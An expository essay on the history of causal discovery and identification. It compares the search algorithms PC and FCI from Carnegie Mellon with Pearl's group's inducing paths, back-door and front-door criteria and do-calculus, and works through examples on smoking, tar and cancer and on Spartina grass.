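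The 1992 paper thanks Spirtes for useful discussions. Its first step relies on a lemma about when two variables are joined and when a variable is a collider, and the paper notes that this lemma is "the basis for the inference algorithm" of Spirtes and Glymour. The same lemma yields the theorem on Markov equivalence, which Pearl's group had first stated in 1989. Spirtes and colleagues credit Verma and Pearl with the theorem and with the idea of a pattern. Carnegie Mellon published the first of these general algorithms, and UCLA supplied much of the theory of what such an algorithm can recover.

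### Hidden common causes

The algorithms so far assume that no unmeasured variable influences two measured ones. When this is false, step 2 may put an arrowhead on both ends of a link. Verma and Pearl give an example with four variables, in which the search finds the links a – b – c – d and makes both b and c colliders. A DAG cannot have arrows both from b to c and from c to b, so their algorithm reports failure. But a hidden variable that causes both b and c would explain the two arrowheads.

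Allowing two-headed arrows does not solve the whole problem. Spirtes and colleagues imagine a chemist who knows that substances A and B form C, which turns into D, and who suspects that A and B also form D without C. The chemist can't control C, so he compares trials in which its concentration happened to be the same. A and D are still correlated, so he announces that the second mechanism exists. But an impurity F affects both C and D. Among trials with the same concentration of C, its causes A and F are dependent, and because F influences D, A and D are correlated too. PC would make the same mistake and draw an arrow from A to D.

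Verma and Pearl worked out when this happens. They defined an inducing path between two measured variables as a path on which every measured variable in between is a collider and every collider is a direct or indirect cause of one of the two ends. The path A → C ← F → D is an example because C is a collider and causes D. In their 1990 paper, they showed that two measured variables are joined by an inducing path exactly when no set of the other measured variables can separate them. They say in the acknowledgement that Glymour had posed the problem of when two models with hidden variables are equivalent, and that Dan Geiger passed it on.

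Carnegie Mellon's Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI), which appeared in the 1993 book, relies on inducing paths. It starts like PC, but when there are hidden common causes, the neighbours of two variables may not include a set that separates them. FCI therefore runs a second round of tests that also uses more distant variables, reached along paths of possible colliders. It then marks the ends of the links. An arrow A → B means A causes B, perhaps indirectly, and a two-headed arrow means the two have a hidden common cause. A circle at one end means the algorithm cannot determine whether an arrowhead belongs there.

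In an invented example with seven measured variables and some hidden ones, FCI can infer that smoking damages the cilia in the lungs. It can also infer that cilia damage and heart disease share a hidden cause and that neither causes the other. But it cannot determine whether income influences smoking or the two only have a common cause.

The UCLA counterpart is the version of IC that Pearl later called IC*. According to Spirtes and colleagues, the early versions did not distinguish a definite arrow from one with an undecided end. They say that Spirtes and Glymour introduced the distinction in 1990 and that Verma and Pearl then adopted it. They add that the UCLA algorithm tests too many subsets to be practical for large problems and sometimes finds the directions of fewer edges than FCI does.

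They also say that the two main claims Verma and Pearl made in 1990 about their algorithm's output were false. The book in turn thanks Verma for finding an error in the original version of Causal Inference, the slower algorithm on which FCI is based. It also refers to a 1992 paper by Spirtes and Verma for proofs of what FCI's output implies. By then the two groups were partly working together on hidden common causes.

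FCI's running time remained a concern. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) modified the algorithm so that the number of tests grows only as a power of the number of variables N, provided that no variable has more than k neighbours. The worst case is of order N²⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾, which is N¹⁰ for three neighbours. At N = 20 that expression is far larger than the number of tests in an exhaustive search, so the result limits how fast the number of tests grows with N but does not guarantee a fast search on a small problem.

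### Glymour's claim to be first

In his interview with Marshall, Glymour also credited his group with the "first correct search algorithms". If a correct algorithm is one that provably returns the right answer when its assumptions hold, then Rebane and Pearl had one for poly-trees in 1987. An even earlier procedure follows from a definition that the statisticians Nanny Wermuth and Steffen Lauritzen published in 1983. Given the order of the variables in time, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one whenever the two are dependent conditional on all the other variables before the later one. Spirtes and colleagues themselves wrote that "in a sense" this solved the discovery problem for faithful systems without hidden common causes, though it was feasible only for very small problems.

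SGS did not require the graph to be a poly-tree or the order of the variables to be known. No earlier UCLA paper offers an algorithm that general, and Verma and Pearl cited SGS when they published their own. Glymour's claim is therefore right for DAGs in general when the order is unknown and there are no hidden common causes, although the algorithm depends on d-separation, which came from Pearl. The claim is weaker for search with hidden common causes, because both groups made early mistakes there and the method in the 1993 book uses UCLA's inducing paths.

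## Search and identification: what each programme sets out to do

Search and identification are separate tasks. Glymour told Marshall that his approach is "automated, data driven search for causal relations, without complete experimental data". Pearl told another interviewer that he concentrates on identification, which means working out whether one can compute a causal effect from a given graph and the distribution of the measured variables and, if so, by what formula. Once he has the formula, he leaves the estimation to ordinary statistics, because that step is no longer causal.

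Each group has nonetheless worked on both search and identification. Pearl's group published a search algorithm, IC. Pearl (1995) noted in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* that the 1993 book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines contains a more complicated equivalent of his back-door criterion for identification.

### From a graph to a formula

The simplest formula for an intervention on X averages over X's parents, so it is no use if one of them is unmeasured. The back-door criterion often gets round this. A set of measured variables Z satisfies it if no member of Z is a direct or indirect effect of X, and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Then

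P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summing over the values z of Z

Pearl's 1995 paper opens with farmers who fumigate their oat fields against eelworms. They choose which plots to treat according to last year's eelworm population, which the researcher doesn't know. In a simplified version of the example, last year's worms affect the yield only through the number in the soil just before treatment. A laboratory can count the worms present at that point, and holding the count constant blocks the path from treatment back through last year's worms to the yield. The researcher can then compute the effect of fumigation without knowing last year's population.

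The front-door criterion covers some cases in which no such set exists. Suppose smoking leaves tar in the lungs, tar causes cancer, and an unmeasured gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. An analyst cannot block the path through the gene but can still compute the effect of smoking in two stages.

1. The effect of smoking on tar is simply the difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers. The only back-door path, smoking ← gene → cancer ← tar, has a collider at cancer, which blocks it.
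2. To find the effect of tar on cancer, one has to deal with the path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer. Holding smoking constant blocks it.

If smoking affects cancer only through tar, the two stages combine into the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) × [Σ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)]

The outer sum is over tar levels z, and the inner sum is over smoking habits x′. In an invented population, half the people smoke.

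| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with tar deposits | 90% | 10% |
| Cancer rate with tar | 30% | 18% |
| Cancer rate without tar | 20% | 8% |

Cancer develops in 29 per cent of smokers and 9 per cent of non-smokers. Averaging over smokers and non-smokers gives a cancer rate of 24 per cent with tar and 14 per cent without. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 14 = 23 per cent, and if nobody did, it would be 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 14 = 15 per cent. Smoking therefore adds 8 percentage points to the cancer rate, and the gene accounts for the other 12 points of the observed 20-point difference.

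This answer depends on the arrows that the graph leaves out. In the discussion printed with Pearl's paper, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth thought that anyone could probably assume such a graph with confidence only in exceptional situations. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin objected that smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where pollution also deposits tar. Pearl replied that anyone can see this assumption in the graph, which shows no such link between smoking and tar. He is right, but being able to see the assumption gives readers no reason to believe it.

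The same paper introduced the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The first rule adds or drops an observation, the second exchanges an intervention for an observation, and the third adds or drops an intervention. Each applies only if a certain d-separation holds in a copy of the graph with some arrows deleted. If the rules can remove every "do", the result is a formula in ordinary probabilities. Pearl derived the front-door formula this way.

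In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough. Huang and Valtorta (2006, online 2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that if an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the rules will derive a formula for it. When no sequence works, no other method can succeed from the same graph and distribution. The simplest such case is an arrow X → Y plus a hidden common cause of X and Y. Two models can share that graph and agree on all the observed probabilities, yet differ in the effect of X. Even if the analyst assumes that the system is linear, identifying the effect also requires a measured variable that is correlated with X, is unrelated to the hidden cause and has no route to Y except through X.

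### What each can do without the other

Suppose that a researcher has the data on smoking, tar and cancer but no graph. In the invented population, each pair of variables is dependent, whether or not the third is held constant, so PC keeps all three links. It directs none of these links because it looks for colliders only where two variables have no link between them. FCI doesn't direct any either. Judged by independence alone, a graph in which cancer causes smoking fits the data equally well. The figure of 8 points came from combining the data with assumed arrows.

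In the car example used earlier to explain PC, by contrast, the independencies in the data were enough to direct every arrow. In his 2015 lecture slides, *Causal Discovery by Computer*, Glymour uses the same pattern of dependencies to show that the car's failure to start causes the lateness and that no hidden variable influences both. If one did, the failure would be a collider between the battery and the hidden variable. The battery would then help to predict lateness among days when the car failed to start, but it doesn't.

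Seeing and doing therefore yield the same probabilities here. If the owner is late on 60 per cent of the days when the car fails and on 10 per cent of other days, we should expect the same rates if somebody disables the car or makes sure it starts. The argument assumes the Causal Markov condition and faithfulness, but it doesn't require anyone to supply a graph.

A search often leaves the direction of some causal relations undetermined. Suppose it returns the pattern X – Y – Z for a linear system in which every variable has variance 1 and the correlation between X and Y is 0.6. If the true graph is X → Y → Z, raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.6. In the other two graphs consistent with the pattern, Y causes X, so raising X does not change Y. The analyst cannot determine from tests of independence whether the effect is 0.6 or 0.

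The same pattern may determine one effect but not another. Spirtes and colleagues applied PC to data on 10,318 Wisconsin high school seniors. PC could not determine whether socioeconomic status affects IQ or the reverse, but all the graphs in the class it found gave the same prediction for the effect of parental encouragement: if encouragement were low for everyone, 9.5 per cent would plan to go to college, and if it were high, 48.4 per cent would. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, gave 6.3 and 57.2 per cent. No experiment was available to check either prediction.

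Some search methods use more information than independence. LiNGAM, which a Finnish and Japanese group published in 2006, can direct every arrow in a linear system without hidden common causes if at most one variable has normally distributed noise. It could therefore choose among the three graphs for the chain if the noise met this condition.

### The Spartina study

In the Spartina grass study described earlier, the biologist Linthurst took five samples at each site to choose variables for a later greenhouse experiment. A regression textbook used these data as its main application, and the first three rows below give the textbook's results.

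| Method | Variables selected |
|---|---|
| Regression on all 14 variables together | Potassium, copper |
| Two stepwise regressions | pH, magnesium, calcium, copper |
| Separate regression on each variable | pH, buffer acidity, calcium, zinc, ammonium |
| PC at significance levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 | pH |

PC chose pH because every other variable except magnesium was either uncorrelated with the mass of grass or became uncorrelated when the analysis held pH constant. But pH stayed correlated with the grass when the analysis held buffer acidity constant. Spirtes and colleagues used the same reasoning as in the car example to argue against a hidden common cause of pH and grass. If there were one, other causes of pH would be correlated with the grass at a given pH, and they were not.

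In the greenhouse, Linthurst grew the grass at three levels of pH and four of salinity, with and without aeration. Growth varied with pH at every level of salinity. The field data had no readings between pH 5.6 and 7.1, so PC was unlikely to detect salinity's effect at pH 6. Spirtes and colleagues reported this effect and concluded that PC's result does not extend to soils near neutral. In his shorter 1999 account, Glymour left out this finding and wrote that salinity had no effect when pH was constant.

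The experiment is good evidence that pH matters and that salinity matters little in soils like those sampled. It did not vary calcium, copper or most of the other measured properties, so PC's results for those remain unchecked. The sample was also small, with 45 observations, so a test at the 0.05 level treats any correlation below about 0.3 as zero. PC still found only pH at the 0.2 significance level, which lowers the correlation threshold to about 0.2, and this is somewhat reassuring.

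### What faithfulness costs

PC and FCI assume faithfulness, whereas someone who starts from a graph can use the back-door criterion without it. Pearl conceded in his article on Haavelmo that nobody can test this assumption from the distribution of the measured variables. He still considered it milder than the assumptions of structural equation modelling, because it is generic and needs no knowledge of the particular problem. By contrast, to use the front-door formula, one must know, for example, that smoking affects cancer only through the measured mediator. This is a fair point in favour of search, though a specialist can at least argue about a specific assumption.

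Glymour also put his reply to Cartwright about the released prisoners in Bayesian terms. Rejecting explanations in which two effects exactly cancel means giving those explanations a prior probability of zero. "Put Bayesianly, Cartwright announced she had different priors", he wrote. He could not see how anyone could do research with her priors, since one can always postulate hidden causes that exactly cancel an observed association.

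Near-cancellation is a harder problem, because the measure-zero argument does not cover it. Suppose payments affect reoffending directly with strength c, and through unemployment with strength a × b, so that the total effect is ab + c. If one draws a, b and c at random between −1 and 1, the total will practically never be exactly zero, but about one time in ten it will be within 0.1 of zero. A study of a few hundred people will often miss an association that weak. PC would then delete the link between payments and reoffending, treat unemployment as a collider, and output a graph in which reoffending causes unemployment.

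A large enough sample solves the problem for any given near-cancellation, but at every sample size some near-cancellations are so close to exact that they would still mislead the search. The proofs that PC finds the right pattern in the limit therefore don't establish how much data is enough. Glymour acknowledged this in 1999 when he wrote that the convergence of his group's algorithms "is not uniform". Spirtes and colleagues also say that the results for PC on very large numbers of variables need a stronger version of faithfulness.

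One option is to replace faithfulness with other assumptions. LiNGAM finds the correct coefficients even when effects cancel exactly, but only if its assumptions about linearity, noise and hidden causes hold.

### The exchange of 1995

Glymour, Spirtes and Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, welcomed Pearl's 1995 paper in a joint comment and described "other virtues" of graphs. A graph represents both causal influences and independencies, and explicit axioms such as the Causal Markov condition connect the two. One can therefore keep the causal hypotheses fixed, vary the axioms, and prove what prediction or search can achieve in each case. Glymour and Spirtes saw search as one of the main uses of the formalism, whereas Pearl took the graph as given in his paper and asked whether it was sufficient to compute an effect.

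They also said that one could derive Pearl's three rules from the Markov condition alone by treating an intervention as an extra "policy" variable in the graph, and that under faithfulness the conditions in the rules are necessary as well as sufficient. Pearl, who had used policy variables himself in 1993, agreed that they have several advantages. He preferred equations because he found them more natural for thinking about how data arise, and because they help with questions about the cause of a particular event. The two sides disagreed here about notation and emphasis, and neither rejected the other's results.

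Other commentators pressed Pearl harder on where the graph comes from. Philip Dawid warned that Pearl said so little about this that he might seem to think it unimportant. David Freedman wrote that Pearl's causal laws are "assumed rather than inferred from the data" and that the next step must be to test them. Pearl answered that scientists can't re-test every assumption in every study. If a randomised trial has shown that vitamin C does not help cancer patients, researchers should be able to rely on that result and leave the corresponding arrow out of the graph in later studies. He did not mention search algorithms in this reply, although his own group had published some.

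The exchange also bears on who deserves credit for Pearl's rules. Pearl acknowledged that the 1993 book inspired much of his investigation and was the first to propose a graphical account of manipulations. In 1999 Glymour went further and described Pearl's rules as based on Spirtes's work and "a special case" of Spirtes's results. Pearl's acknowledgement supports Glymour on influence, but in 1995 Glymour had made only the weaker claim that the rules were derivable from the Markov condition. James Robins, who had a rival method, wrote at the time that Pearl's rules were "path-breaking" and went far beyond his own and others' results.

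### Identification from a class of graphs

If a search returns a class of graphs, one can ask whether a single formula gives the effect in all of them. Spirtes and his colleagues were already making predictions from such classes in 1993. In *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) described their work on this problem as a marriage of the two approaches. Their method takes the output of FCI, a partial ancestral graph (PAG), and looks for a formula that is valid for every graph the PAG represents. There are usually too many graphs to check each one separately.

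In *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence*, Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) call the need for a complete graph the "Achilles heel" of earlier identification methods. They adapt the do-calculus to PAGs and give an algorithm that also handles effects within a subgroup. Both are complete, so if the algorithm fails, the effect is not identifiable in at least one graph of the class. In the car example, the PAG contains an arrow from the car's failure to lateness that no hidden common cause can account for, so the effect is computable. In the PAG for smoking, tar and cancer, every link is undecided at both ends, so the algorithm must fail. These proofs assume that the PAG is correct, so the difficulties with faithfulness and small samples remain.

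Background knowledge can narrow the class. If the analyst knows that X comes before Y in the chain X – Y – Z, the first link must be X → Y. Since Y is not a collider, the second must be Y → Z, and the effect of X on Y is 0.6. An MPDAG is a pattern with such knowledge and all its consequences added. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) gives a complete algorithm for identifying effects within subgroups in these graphs.

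Another 2025 paper, *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence*, deals with searches that leave several candidate classes, for instance because PC's tests lacked power. Suppose A causes B in one candidate, while the other implies that they are independent. If nothing confounds A and B in either candidate, the probability of B after setting A equals its observed probability given A in both, so the analyst can compute the effect without deciding which candidate is right.

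Until recently, work on PAGs also assumed that the way people or things enter the sample does not distort the data. In a garage that sees only cars that won't start, flat batteries and empty tanks will be dependent, even if they are independent among cars in general. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, extended the calculus and the algorithm to such samples and proved the algorithm complete. The algorithm computes the effect within the selected group, which for the garage would be cars that won't start.

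Even when an effect is not identifiable, the class may show which experiments are worth doing. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, consider an agent that repeatedly tries interventions to find the one with the best outcome. Given only a PAG, their algorithm looks for the sets of variables that could be the best to intervene on in at least one of the graphs the PAG represents. In the chain, for example, if there are no hidden common causes and the agent wants to raise Z, it need not experiment on X, because X can affect Z only through Y.
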